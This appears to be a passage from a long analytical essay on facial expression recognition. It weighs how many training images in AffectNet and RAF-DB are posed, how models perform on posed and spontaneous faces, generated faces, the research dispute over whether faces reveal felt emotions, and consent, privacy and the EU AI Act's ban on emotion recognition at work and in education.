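A still also depends on someone's choice of moment. Kim, Küster and colleagues (2023), in *Human and machine recognition of dynamic and static facial expressions*, compared videos with single frames taken from them. Frames from the peak of the intended emotion were at least as easy to recognise as the videos, but frames from the peak of another emotion were harder. A picture that an editor chose to illustrate surprise is probably close to the peak of that emotion, whereas an hour of footage of a driver mostly shows other moments.

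*Human perception and biosignal-based identification of posed and spontaneous smiles* notes that posed and spontaneous expressions often appear mixed. A bride who smiles because the photographer asked her to may also be very happy, so a posed expression isn't necessarily false. Whether a spontaneous expression reveals a feeling is a separate question.

### How many images are posed?

Khan and Stinson tried to count the posed images in AffectNet and RAF-DB. They judged 46.5% of 381 AffectNet images and 35.3% of 380 RAF-DB images to be posed. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 41% to 52% and from 30% to 40%. For the two samples together the share was 40.9%, with an interval of roughly 37% to 44%. (The paper prints AffectNet's interval for the combined figure by mistake.)

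They found no established method for recognising posed photographs, so they took a rule for smiles from an earlier study and added three signs of their own. Each criterion can err in both directions:

| Sign of posing | Posed faces it can miss | Spontaneous faces it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Smile with parted lips but without AU6 | Deliberate smiles with raised cheeks | Slight smiles |
| Recognisable actor in a film or TV scene | Actors the judge does not know | An actor who really laughs during a take |
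| Plain background in a single colour | People posing in a garden or kitchen | Someone who happens to stand in front of a wall |
| Direct gaze together with strong artificial light | Models who look away from the camera | A party guest caught by a flash |

The smile criterion has been studied the most, but the evidence for it has weakened. Psychologists once thought that only about 20% of people could raise their cheeks (AU6) at will, which would have made AU6 a good sign of a real smile. *Analysis of eye movements in the judgment of enjoyment and non-enjoyment smiles* cites three later studies in which people produced AU6 when asked to pose a smile, and two in which it appeared under unpleasant circumstances. The 2020 comparison of smiles also found a difference in the strength of AU6, whereas Khan and Stinson only checked whether it was present.

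The rule also leaves out closed-mouth smiles, because Khan and Stinson required parted lips for both genuine and posed smiles. A closed-mouth smile presumably had to be judged by the image's background and lighting. AffectNet images may have little background to judge, because Mollahosseini and colleagues planned to distribute them as cropped faces.

People are not very good at telling genuine expressions from posed ones, even with smiles. *Focusing on Mouth Movement to Improve Genuine Smile Recognition* cites accuracies of about 55% in some studies and about 70% in others, where guessing would give 50%. Khan and Stinson do not report how many people judged each image or how often they agreed.

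If the error rates of the criteria were known, correcting for them would be easy. Suppose the criteria flag a share $s$ of posed images and a share $f$ of spontaneous ones. If they flag a share $q$ of the whole sample, the true share of posed images is

$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

For AffectNet, $q$ is 0.465. If the criteria correctly flagged 70% of posed images and wrongly flagged 15% of spontaneous ones, the true share of posed images would be 57%. If those rates were 80% and 30%, it would be 33%. Researchers could estimate both rates by applying the criteria to frames from laboratory databases, where the origin of each expression is known. They would have to leave out signs that come from the studio, such as a plain background.

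Khan and Stinson's figure for posed faces may not hold for AffectNet as a whole, because they took equal numbers of images for each emotion label. Happy faces made up about an eighth of their sample but 46% of the labelled files they sampled from. They do not give separate results for each emotion. Assuming the other emotions all had the same rate as one another, about 40% of faces in the whole dataset would be posed if 30% of the happy faces were, and about 56% if 70% of the happy faces were.

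Their significance test adds little, because the null hypothesis was that a completely wild dataset would contain no posed images, and a single posed image refutes that. It would be more useful to compare the share of posed images with the share in private photo collections, or in the results of web searches without an emotion word.

Despite these problems, the true share is unlikely to be close to zero. The audit is good evidence that "in the wild" expressions are not necessarily spontaneous, but much weaker evidence that the share in AffectNet is near 46% rather than 30% or 60%. AffectNet's share is higher than RAF-DB's even though its makers excluded stock sites. Part of the gap may be because RAF-DB's pictures came from Flickr, where many people upload their own photographs.

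### Accuracy on posed and spontaneous faces

Models usually score lower on spontaneous expressions, but the comparisons rarely change only that one thing.

| Study | Posed | Spontaneous | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krumhuber and colleagues (commercial software) | 70.3% accuracy | 44.5% accuracy | Spontaneous videos were longer, with smaller faces and more head movement |
| Gaya-Morey and colleagues (models trained and tested on the same dataset) | F1 of 0.61 to 0.98 on most sets | F1 of 0.22 to 0.48 | Spontaneous images were frames taken from videos |

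Software can recognise some kinds of posed expression more easily than others. In the study by Krumhuber and colleagues, it recognised 97% of the expressions in two databases whose performers had been told exactly what to do, but only 34% in GEMEP, where actors played out emotional scenarios. Recognition rates for the five spontaneous databases ranged from 26% to 58%, so the software did better on at least one of them than on GEMEP.

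Expressions acted by amateurs can also be hard to read. Ian Goodfellow collected 1,500 pictures of colleagues acting out FER2013's seven categories. Human accuracy was 68% (±5 points) on these pictures and 65% (±5 points) on FER2013.

How closely a face matches the textbook pattern may affect recognition more than whether it is posed. Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020), in *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*, cite an experiment that used no spontaneous expressions. Software recognised 89% of the intense, stereotyped expressions but only 21% of the subtle ones, while people recognised 88% and 79%.

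Dupré and colleagues tested eight commercial systems on 937 videos. The systems recognised between 48% and 62% of the expressions, while people recognised 72%. Most systems did worse on the spontaneous videos than on the posed ones. However, the makers of the spontaneous database had labelled the videos by their own judgement, and only three of the 470 spontaneous videos showed anger.

Models trained on web photographs can still do much worse on spontaneous expressions than on posed ones. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (Hallmen, Kampa and André, 2026) tested five models trained on AffectNet, one of them also on RAF-DB, on pictures and videos of children. The models recognised 66% to 96% of posed expressions in 80 studio portraits. On one set of spontaneous videos they scored 30% to 42%, while always answering "happy" would have scored 34%. On another set, they were barely better than chance at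 telling which states were present.

Part of this drop has causes other than spontaneity. The children in the videos moved and talked, so their mouths were often open because they were speaking. The labels also described whole clips, although most frames were neutral or in between expressions. Hallmen and colleagues conclude that such videos need models that follow movement over time.

Training on spontaneous faces does not guarantee better results. *FRAME VR* (2026) describes a model trained on the facial movements of people in virtual reality. Its accuracy across six emotions was 32.2% on their spontaneous expressions and 32.4% on posed expressions from another dataset. A model that used only the timeline, with no facial data, reached 70.3% on the spontaneous expressions. The emotion labels may therefore reflect what people were watching more than how their faces moved.

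These results weaken the best defence of scraped datasets, that models trained on AffectNet generalise well to other datasets. Only four of the 24 datasets that Gaya-Morey and colleagues compared were designed to capture spontaneous expressions, so the average score across them mostly reflects posed faces. Models trained on other datasets did particularly badly on those four.

The posed images may also inflate AffectNet's benchmark scores. Its validation set has equal numbers of images for each emotion, like Khan and Stinson's sample, so their estimate that 46.5% of images are posed fits this set better than the training data. With that share of posed images, a model that scores 64% overall and does 26 points better on posed faces, as the software did in the study by Krumhuber and colleagues, would recognise about 78% of the posed faces but 52% of the spontaneous ones.

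It is still unclear whether posed training images cause the lower accuracy on spontaneous faces, and Khan and Stinson leave the question for future work. One could sort part of AffectNet into posed and spontaneous images, train one copy of a network on each set, using equal numbers of images, and test both copies on spontaneous faces. If both copies did equally well, the posed images would mainly be a problem for testing.

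### Generated faces

Generated faces are an extreme form of stock photo, because each picture exists only to illustrate the words in a prompt. For *EMONET-FACE*, Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025) used the image generators Midjourney and Flux to make more than 200,000 of them. A typical prompt describes a close-up photo of a Black or African American man of 30 who seems to feel amusement, with synonyms such as "mirth" and "silliness". The prompts also specify neutral backgrounds, one of Khan and Stinson's signs of posing.

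The collection has 40 categories, including bitterness, fatigue and intoxication. For the test set of 2,500 images, four psychology experts per image rated every emotion from 0 to 7. A larger set of 19,999 images has yes-or-no judgements, and a language model labelled the largest set of 203,201 images.

A dataset of generated faces can be built without asking people to pose or taking their photographs from the web, although the generators were trained on existing pictures and a generated face may resemble a real person. The makers can also choose the demographic mix. Schuhmann and colleagues asked for 45% men, 45% women and 10% non-binary people, aged 20 to 80 and from 14 ethnic backgrounds. Using the same mix for every emotion avoids the link between demographic group and emotion label found in scraped datasets.

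A generated face doesn't show a real person who felt an emotion, so its label can only reflect the prompt or what observers see. With a photograph of a real woman, there is a fact about whether she was angry, even if nobody recorded it.

Annotators often disagreed about which emotions the faces showed. The experts' agreement on the test set, measured by weighted kappa, averaged only 0.20, not far above chance. On a similar measure, agreement was 0.58 for elation and slightly below zero for interest. In the yes-or-no set, three annotators in a row confirmed the target emotion in only about 45% of the images. Schuhmann and colleagues report that their model agrees with the experts about as well as the experts agree with each other, which is a low standard.

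Demographically balanced prompts do not ensure that a generator depicts each group's emotions in the same way. Generators learn what "anger" looks like from captioned pictures, which probably include many of the same stock photos and film stills that a search engine would return. If those pictures show angry men shouting and angry women pouting, a generator can reproduce the difference. A model trained on the generated faces would then learn the stereotype, even if each label had equal numbers of men and women.

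Schuhmann and colleagues checked the images by hand for obvious stereotypes and harmful content, and removed one inappropriate image from the set of 19,999. Such a check can catch an offensive picture but not a small average difference between groups across hundreds of faces. Coding the action units for each group under the same emotion prompt would be a better test. Schuhmann and colleagues also screened out ambiguous expressions by hand, which probably made the remaining faces more stereotyped. They acknowledge that it is still unclear how well models trained on generated faces work on ordinary photographs.

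### Systems that read deliberate signals

One reply to these criticisms is that posed faces are the right training data for some systems. Khan and Stinson themselves recommend using FER to read expressions that people show on purpose. They draw on the psychologist Alan Fridlund, who regards facial expressions as social signals. On this view, a robot that stops when its user frowns at it needs to recognise a deliberate frown much more than it needs to detect real annoyance.

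This is a good argument for games, avatars and other systems that people knowingly control with their faces. It does not apply to driver monitoring or pain assessment, where the person may not be trying to communicate anything. Khan and Stinson consider communication a much better use than security.

Even for deliberate signals, stock photos may be the wrong examples. A stock model has to make anger obvious to strangers who know nothing about the situation. Someone frowning at a robot that has just dropped a cup can rely on the situation to explain the frown, and may barely move their eyebrows. Developers of such a robot would do better to record people signalling to it than to download stock photos of angry people.

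## Whether a face shows what a person feels

Microsoft once offered developers a service that promised to detect what a person was feeling from video of the face. Its categories were the same eight as AffectNet's. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, quote the company's description, according to which these emotions are "universally communicated with particular facial expressions". A model trained on scraped photographs can only support such a promise if four things are true:

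1. The label records the emotion that observers perceive.
2. Observers perceive the emotion that the face expresses.
3. The face expresses the emotion that the person feels.
4. The model reproduces the label.

### The label and the model

In AffectNet and RAF-DB, annotators looked at each face and chose a category, so the labels mostly record what somebody perceived. This is less clearly true of FER2013, because its labellers apparently checked faces against search keywords and categories were assigned afterwards.

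Annotators also had to choose from a short list of labels, which can create agreement. Barrett and colleagues review experiments in which people matched posed faces to emotion words or stories that the researchers supplied. The results support the idea that each emotion has its own facial expression, even when the researchers have invented both the emotion and the expression. Participants can presumably work out by elimination which word belongs to an unfamiliar face.

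Models reproduce the labels fairly well. The two models that Khan and Stinson audited had reported accuracies of 66.3% on AffectNet and 89.0% on RAF-DB. These figures measure agreement with the labels, so better networks could raise them without getting better at identifying what the people in the pictures felt.

### What observers perceive

When people choose their own words, they agree on some faces far more than on others. In Srinivasan and Martinez's study of web faces, agreement on the emotion ranged from 22% for one expression to 89% for another. They concluded that software might be good enough to search a photo album but not to help decide a court case.

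What observers see in a face also depends on what they know about the situation. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, participants rated photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios, and their judgements changed when they were also given the scenarios. Of the 13 emotions the actors portrayed, only fear, happiness and surprise had a moderately reliable and specific set of facial movements. These portrayals are not evidence of how people look when they feel an emotion, but actors have more practice than most people at making an emotion visible.

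Observers in different places can read the same face differently. According to Barrett and colleagues, Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western psychologists call fear as a sign of threat or anger. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence of universal emotion perception in two studies in northern Tanzania. The 2026 paper *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* notes that people in East Asian cultures often do worse than Westerners at recognising fear, surprise, anger and disgust. In such tests, "recognising" an emotion means choosing the researchers' label, which Barrett and colleagues would call agreement rather than accuracy.

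*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* identified 28 patterns of facial movement with distinct emotional meanings and counted 21 of them as largely shared across six countries, although five of the 21 were not statistically significant in Ethiopia. Labels from one country will therefore often make sense in another, but a developer would have to check which ones do.

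### Four conditions for inferring a feeling

Anyone who sees a smile and concludes that the person is happy is reasoning backwards, from a visible effect to a hidden cause. Barrett and colleagues call this a reverse inference. It requires the probability of the emotion given the face, which is different from the probability of the face given the emotion. They set four conditions that a facial configuration must meet before anyone can treat it as the expression of an emotion:

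| Condition | What it would mean for scowls and anger | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Angry people usually scowl | Weak for most emotions |
| Specificity | People rarely scowl when they are not angry | Most studies do not report it |
| Generalisability | Both hold outside the laboratory and in other cultures | No measurements of spontaneous expressions in small, remote societies |
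| Validity | A scowl justifies the conclusion that the person really is angry | Almost never tested |

Barrett and colleagues take their reliability figures from a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, people made the predicted face in 19% of emotional episodes, with a range from 15% to 25% depending on the emotion. The average correlation between the intensity of the expression and the measure of emotion was 0.32, within the 0.20 to 0.39 range that Barrett and colleagues class as weak evidence. People scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than expected by chance, but not most of the time.

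Validity is the hardest condition to test, because researchers have no objective measure of anger to compare a scowl with. Blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same when someone is angry, and the patterns of brain activity that one study finds do not reappear in the next. Researchers therefore ask people how they feel, ask observers what those people feel, or assume that an insult makes people angry. All three methods can be wrong. Some people cannot put their feelings into words, so a weak link between faces and reported feelings may partly reflect poor reports.

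Aleix Martinez, one of the review's five authors, also co-wrote the study of 7.2 million web faces, so the dispute is not simply between psychologists and engineers.

### How likely is anger, given a scowl?

Barrett says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. Her later opinion article in Scientific American, *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, gives a figure of about 35% for people in urban cultures, including partial scowls. The chance that a scowling person is angry is a different measure from both figures, because it also depends on how common anger is and how often people scowl for other reasons.

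The following example takes the 25% from Barrett, but its other numbers are invented. A camera checks the faces of office workers at 2,000 moments. They are angry at 5% of these moments. When they are not angry, they still scowl 10% of the time, because they are concentrating or squinting at a screen. The 100 angry moments produce 25 scowls and the other 1,900 produce 190. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(\text{anger}\mid\text{scowl})=\frac{0.25\times0.05}{0.25\times0.05+0.10\times0.95}\approx 0.12.$$

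A scowl more than doubles the chance that a person is angry, from 5% to 12%, so it carries some information. But if software reported anger at every scowl, 88% of those reports would be wrong, and it would still miss 75 of the 100 angry moments.

Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter most. Apart from Barrett's 25% and 35%, all the inputs are invented.

| Scowls when angry | Scowls when not angry | Moments of anger | Chance of anger given a scowl |
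|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 5% | 12% |
| 35% | 10% | 5% | 16% |
| 100% | 10% | 5% | 34% |
| 25% | 2% | 5% | 40% |
| 25% | 10% | 30% | 52% |
| 25% | 25% | 5% | 5% |

Even if everyone scowled whenever they were angry, only about a third of the scowls in this office would come from anger. It would help more if people scowled less often when they were not angry, but most studies leave out how often they do. Inferring anger from a scowl is also safer where anger is common, such as at a complaints desk, but staff there have little need for software to detect it.

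The example assumes that the software recognises every scowl and never mistakes another face for one. A real network might give each scowl a score of 0.9 for anger. At best, that score estimates how often the dataset's annotators would label such a face angry. It does not account for how often people in this office are angry.

### Studies that measured feelings

Durán and Fernández-Dols, whose meta-analysis produced the 19% figure, published a more detailed version, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, in 2021. It found that the complete predicted expression accompanied the emotion in only about 13% of cases, or 23% when partial expressions were also counted. The correlation between the intensity of the reported emotion and that of the expression averaged 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust, the basic emotion with the fewest images in AffectNet, and weakest for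 surprise.

A 2023 comment, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It points out that the association is larger than 76% of the effects found in earlier meta-analyses in personality and social psychology, and may be 50% larger than a typical effect in social psychology. It also argues that the link would have been stronger if Durán and Fernández-Dols had included studies of amusement in the happiness category, and studies that compare the same person at different moments.

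Both sides can be right, because a correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that faces and feelings are connected but is much less useful for judging what one person feels. If strength of expression and strength of feeling both follow a normal distribution, someone whose expression is stronger than the median has a 60% chance of also having a stronger feeling than the median, compared with 50% by chance.

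Errors in measurement could hide part of the link. If self-reports had a reliability of 0.7 and the coding of faces 0.8 (both numbers are invented), the true correlation would be

$$\frac{0.30}{\sqrt{0.7\times0.8}}\approx 0.40.$$

That would raise the 60% to about 63%.

Someone who knows a colleague's usual face may notice a slight tightening of the mouth that means nothing to a stranger. A model cannot learn to compare a person's expression with their usual face from a scraped dataset that has only one photograph of each person.

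*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* comes closer to the comparison FER needs. Participants in North America, Europe and Japan watched videos, reported their feelings and had their faces recorded, which produced 45,231 reaction videos. At least 12 dimensions of facial expression distinguished the feelings they reported. According to Hume AI, the company of the psychologist Alan Cowen, who worked on the study, another 3,293 people judged from the recordings what the participants felt, without knowing what they had watched. The study therefore has both reported and perceived emotions for the same faces.

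This is better evidence for the defenders than any result on AffectNet. But with so many recordings, even a weak link can be statistically reliable, so a developer cannot tell from the number of dimensions how often a model would be right about one person. A more useful figure would be how often observers, or a model trained on their labels, chose the emotion the person had reported.

### Smiles after a judo match

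In *Are smiles a sign of happiness?*, Crivelli, Carrera and Fernández-Dols (2014) filmed 55 winners at a Spanish under-23 judo championship, choosing a situation in which people were almost certainly happy. Trained coders examined the first seven seconds after each match frame by frame. Only 13 winners smiled. Eight of them showed a Duchenne smile, with raised cheeks, which many psychologists have taken as the sign of real enjoyment. All eight were gesturing to the audience. In a second study, 25 of 119 winners in international matches showed a Duchenne smile within five seconds. In both studies, the most common movements were an open mouth and a lowered head.

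The studies provide weaker evidence on whether happier winners smile more. Twenty medallists in the first study filled in a questionnaire within half an hour of the final matches. Those who had shown a Duchenne smile rated their happiness at 6.3 out of 7 on average, and the others at 5.3. The difference was not statistically significant, but the averages imply that only six of the 20 had shown such a smile, too few to rule out a real difference. In the second study, Crivelli and colleagues did not ask the winners how they felt and used winning a medal as a stand-in for greater happiness. The odds of a Duchenne smile were about six times higher during social interaction and 2.6 times higher after a medal match, though the medal result just missed significance.

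*The Thrill of Victory and the Agony of Defeat* (Matsumoto and Willingham, 2006) reported a much higher rate at the Athens Olympics, where 29 of 40 winners of medal matches (73%) showed Duchenne smiles. In the two later studies, 24 of 78 winners of medal matches (31%) did. Crivelli and colleagues point out that the Athens study relied on still pictures by a professional sports photographer. Photographers are more likely to press the shutter when a face is striking, which may explain part of the gap. Scraped photographs have been selected in the same way, and then again by a search engine, so they may make faces and feelings seem more closely linked than they are in ordinary life.

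### Expressions as social signals

The judo results fit Alan Fridlund's theory that people use their faces to influence one another. In this view, a smile can greet, reassure, invite cooperation or soften an embarrassing moment, and its meaning depends on who is there and what is going on. Smiles and happiness often occur together because happy people often want to do these things, but a happy person with nobody to smile at has little reason to smile.

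Crivelli and colleagues describe an earlier study of Olympic gold medallists that helps separate happiness from social interaction as explanations for smiling. The athletes smiled up to 76% of the time while they received their medals and greeted the crowd, but only 10% of the time while they waited behind the podium and 3% during the national anthem. Those who were later asked reported similar happiness throughout the ceremony.

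People also smile when they are alone, which is a difficulty for the theory. Fridlund answers that they may have an audience in mind. This is plausible for someone reading a message from a friend, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody can rule out an imagined audience. The two explanations can also both be true of the same smile, as when a woman smiles at her friends because she is happy and wants them to know it.

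Most people who look into a camera know that somebody will see the picture. If the social explanation is right, people in scraped photographs may therefore smile for that audience whether or not they are happy.

### Replies from Ekman and Keltner

A closer link between faces and feelings has strong supporters. In 2014, Ekman and the psychologist Dacher Keltner answered a newspaper article by Barrett in a piece that the Paul Ekman Group also published. They first argue that Darwin and his successors held only that a specific set of expressions was universal, so findings about other faces do not count against that claim.

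They then cite nearly 200 replications in which people from very different cultures matched these expressions to emotion words. The best-known participants lived in New Guinea and had seen few outsiders and no media portrayals of emotion. To answer the objection about word lists, they cite a study by Haidt and Keltner in which people in rural India and the United States described the faces in their own words and still largely agreed. All of this is evidence that people share ideas about what faces mean, but it cannot establish what the people in the pictures felt, since most were posing.

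Ekman also asked people in New Guinea to show how they would look in various emotional situations. The expressions came from nine people. The 2026 review *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* reports that Americans recognised the expressions "with high accuracy". Barrett and colleagues put the accuracy at 73% for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger, 46% for disgust, 27% for surprise and 18% for fear. The American students had six words to choose from, so guessing would give about 17%.

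Ekman and Keltner's strongest evidence on feelings comes from studies of spontaneous expressions, of which they count more than a hundred. In one of the first, Japanese and American participants showed the same expressions when they were alone but different ones in public. Ekman proposes that people everywhere have the same basic expressions but learn to control them in company. This would explain many of the weak correlations even if faces and feelings are linked. It is still a problem for FER, because if people hide or change their expressions when others can see them, a photograph taken for others to see is poor evidence of what they feel.

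The two sides disagree on physiology. Ekman and Keltner write that the expressions coincide with distinct patterns in the body and brain, and that making the faces on purpose also produces such patterns. Barrett and colleagues reply that later meta-analyses of hundreds of experiments found no specific pattern of bodily changes for any emotion. The meta-analyses are stronger evidence than individual studies, although there could be patterns that current instruments are too crude to detect.

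The World Economic Forum's *This is what the Olympics tell us about human emotion* (2016) describes a comparison of more than 4,800 photographs of sighted and blind judo athletes, about half of whom had been blind from birth. Both groups produced the same kinds of expressions after winning or losing. People who have never seen a face cannot have copied these expressions by sight, so the result supports an inborn basis for the movements. But an inborn smile can still serve a social purpose. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment in which preschool children smiled and thanked an adult for a broken pair of sunglasses, and visually impaired children did the same.

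Barrett's view is not the consensus among emotion researchers. In a 2014 survey, 119 of the 149 who replied saw compelling evidence for universal signals of emotion in the face or voice. The survey did not cover how much expressions vary, and a signal can be universal without being reliable enough to show what a particular person feels.

### Sixteen expressions in 144 countries

The largest study supporting the view that faces show feelings is Cowen and Keltner (2020), *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*. The team used one neural network to label facial expressions in six million public videos from 144 countries, and others to identify the situation, such as a wedding. Expressions labelled "awe" were more common in videos of fireworks, and those labelled "triumph" were more common in videos of sporting events. When the team compared 12 regions of the world, about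 70% of the associations between expressions and situations were shared across regions.

The study avoids several weaknesses of scraped photographs. The researchers took half of the videos from mobile phones because phone recordings are more likely to show natural expressions. For the other half, the network identified the situation only from titles and descriptions, so a smiling face could not cause it to classify the situation as a party. The associations in this half were similar but slightly weaker.

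The expression labels came, more conventionally, from human annotators. Cowen and Prasad (2021), in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*, explain that annotators watched clips with one face highlighted and chose from 28 categories. They were given no training, definitions or examples, because the aim was to capture how an average person would perceive the expression. According to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, the annotators were English speakers in India who gave 273,599 ratings of 186,744 short clips, or about 1.5 ratings per clip, not much more than AffectNet's one.

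The annotators could apparently also see the setting around each face. If they called a face triumphant partly because it was in a stadium, the network would learn to give that name to whatever faces people make in stadiums, and would later label faces "triumph" at sporting events all over the world. The faces would still have to be similar from region to region, which is an important result, but the emotion word attached to them could come from the setting.

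The number 16 also depends partly on the software. Cowen and Prasad say they tested the network on the 16 expressions it handled best. There may be other expressions that people make just as consistently but that the network could not identify.

Nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt. Cowen agreed that facial movements did not reveal what people felt, and told Scientific American that the same expression at a sporting event might go with a more positive feeling in one culture than in another. The study is good evidence that people in many countries make similar faces in similar situations. Inferring joy from a face also requires assuming that people at weddings feel what their faces suggest, and some of them are probably bored or miserable.

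### Why a scraped image cannot be checked

Laboratory researchers can at least ask participants how they feel, but the person in a scraped photograph is usually unknown. The picture may also be years old, and the expression may have lasted less than a second. Even someone who recognised herself in AffectNet would probably not remember what she felt at that moment. Adding annotators does not help, because they see only the same picture.

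A high test score is no evidence about feelings either, because it only measures agreement with the annotators. A little algebra shows how far such agreement can take a developer. Let $a$ be the correlation between a model's valence scores and the annotators' scores, and $b$ the correlation between the annotators' scores and what people felt. The correlation between the model's scores and the feelings must then lie between

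$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\quad\text{and}\quad ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

With invented values of 0.9 for $a$ and 0.3 for $b$, the range runs from −0.15 to 0.69. If the model's departures from the labels are unrelated to feelings, the result is 0.27, while a model that reproduced the labels perfectly would reach 0.30. Once a model matches its annotators' labels this closely, further gains in accuracy add almost nothing, and the developer needs to know $b$, which no scraped dataset can supply.

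### What a measure of perceived expression can support

Many researchers make the narrower claim that FER estimates how observers would describe a visible expression. This claim does not depend on what the person felt, and it can be tested with a dataset of annotated photographs. Researchers must still specify the observers, because "perceived as angry" may mean different things to an annotator in Denver and a student in Seoul, and neither meaning may match that of the people who will use the system.

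The narrower claim, about how a face looks to viewers, is enough for finding smiling pictures in a photo collection, checking whether readers are likely to see a portrait as stern, or studying how newspapers depict politicians. Developers animating an avatar can do without emotion words and copy the action units.

A prediction of how observers would read a face is not enough to judge whether a job applicant is enthusiastic, a pupil is bored or a traveller has hostile intentions. These uses depend on the person's state of mind, and calling the output "perceived emotion" does not change that if an employer or a border guard treats it as a fact about the person.

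Some systems could avoid the chain of inference by predicting an outcome that somebody can check. Jeffrey Cohn, a psychologist who reviewed the study of 144 countries, told Scientific American that software could help measure the severity of depression within a clinical interview, but not detect depressed people on the street. Without assuming that a lowered brow means sadness, developers could compare facial movements with clinicians' diagnoses for the same patients, then test the result on new patients in the same kind of interview. They would need recordings of people whose condition is known, which they cannot get from a web search for "sad woman".

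## Consent, privacy and the law

The makers of FER2013 and AffectNet did not ask the people in the pictures for permission, and mostly could not have, because a search engine returns a face and a web address but seldom a name. A woman in one of the pictures may not know that the dataset exists, that an annotator in Denver labelled her angry, or that a later audit classed her as Latino. Some of the people are young children, who could not have given valid consent on their own.

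Someone who puts a wedding photo on a blog has agreed to let people look at it, but not to have it used as a labelled example of happiness. Defenders of scraped datasets usually argue that the pictures were already public, that the files contain no names, and that nobody could write to hundreds of thousands of strangers. These points are true, but they don't settle the questions of consent and privacy. Leaving out names gives weak protection when face search engines can match one picture of a person with others. The risk is greater for AffectNet, whose faces average about 425 pixels across, than for the 48-pixel faces in FER2013.

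RAF-DB's pictures came from Flickr, where a photographer may grant a copyright licence that lets others reuse a picture. The photographer cannot normally consent on behalf of the person in it.

### Access to the datasets and removal

FER2013 has been on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, since 2013. Anyone who opens an account and accepts the contest rules can download it, and other users have posted copies elsewhere. The University of Denver gives AffectNet to researchers who request it and sign an agreement to use it only for research. Students have to apply through a supervisor. But Kaggle also has unofficial copies of AffectNet, which people can download without signing the agreement.

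Neither Goodfellow and colleagues nor Mollahosseini and colleagues describe a way for people to have their pictures removed. To find their own picture in FER2013, a person would have to look through 35,887 small greyscale faces, with no names or web addresses to search. Someone who found their picture in AffectNet could ask the university to delete it from its own copy, but the university could not delete the copies on other people's computers or undo the picture's small influence on models already trained on it.

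### The dispute over "Excavating AI"

Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and the artist Trevor Paglen published the best-known criticism of such collections, *Excavating AI*, in 2019. They argued that training sets sort strangers' pictures into categories that nobody has justified. One of their examples was JAFFE, the laboratory dataset of ten Japanese women, which they said relied on the assumption that a few emotion words could describe what a face shows. They also displayed pictures from JAFFE and other datasets at an exhibition in Milan.

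Michael Lyons, one of JAFFE's creators, replied to Crawford and Paglen in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020). The ten women had agreed to the use of their pictures in non-commercial research but not in an art gallery, and Lyons said that Crawford and Paglen had not asked for permission. He accused them of doing what they criticised others for. He also objected to their account of the dataset, because JAFFE includes observers' ratings of each face on several emotions and so does not treat the posed emotion as the only possible description.

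Lyons has the better case on consent. Critics need to show people what a dataset contains, but JAFFE has only ten subjects and its creators are easy to reach, so asking permission was practical, as it never was for AffectNet. But his reply does not weaken the case against scraped datasets. If it is wrong to show ten women's faces in ways they did not agree to, it is hard to see why it would be acceptable to distribute hundreds of thousands of faces without any consent.

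Crawford and Paglen also worried about datasets disappearing. When a university or company quietly deletes a controversial collection, outsiders can no longer study its flaws. Researchers were able to count the angry men and happy women in AffectNet only because they could still get the files. Limiting access to people who are auditing a dataset would allow this kind of study, which deletion prevents, and would protect the privacy of the people pictured better than free downloads do.

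### What EU law counts as emotion recognition

The European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, which includes facial images that software has processed. The Act also applies to companies outside Europe that sell there, wherever their models were trained (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

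Recital 18, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the EU AI Act, lists examples of emotions, which include happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, disgust and contempt in the copy published by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. Fear is the only one of AffectNet's emotions missing. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out that the list is not exhaustive, so the omission probably doesn't matter.

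The recital excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a camera that checks whether a lorry driver is falling asleep is not an emotion recognition system. It also excludes "the mere detection of readily apparent expressions", such as a frown or a smile, unless somebody uses them to identify or infer emotions.

This is close to the distinction between an expression and a felt emotion. A camera that waits until everyone is smiling to take a picture only detects an expression. If a shop manager uses the same detector to find out which cashiers are unhappy, that is emotion recognition, even if the output is renamed from "happy" to "smiling".

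It is less clear how the law applies to a system whose developer claims only to predict how observers would describe a face. The developer could argue that the system infers the observers' opinion rather than the person's emotion, but that defence would be weak if an employer used the output to judge applicants.

### The ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", as quoted by the American privacy organisation EPIC (2024). Recital 44, reprinted by DATUREX, justifies the ban by citing doubts about the science, the intrusiveness of the systems and the imbalance of power in these settings. Employees, for example, can't easily refuse to be filmed.

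The ban exempts systems used for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, this exception is narrow and does not cover general monitoring of stress or burnout at work. The guidelines also extend the ban to job applicants. Wolters Kluwer adds that an organisation whose system might pick up workers needs safeguards to prevent it from detecting their emotions. A shop that analyses customers' faces would therefore have to exclude its cashiers.

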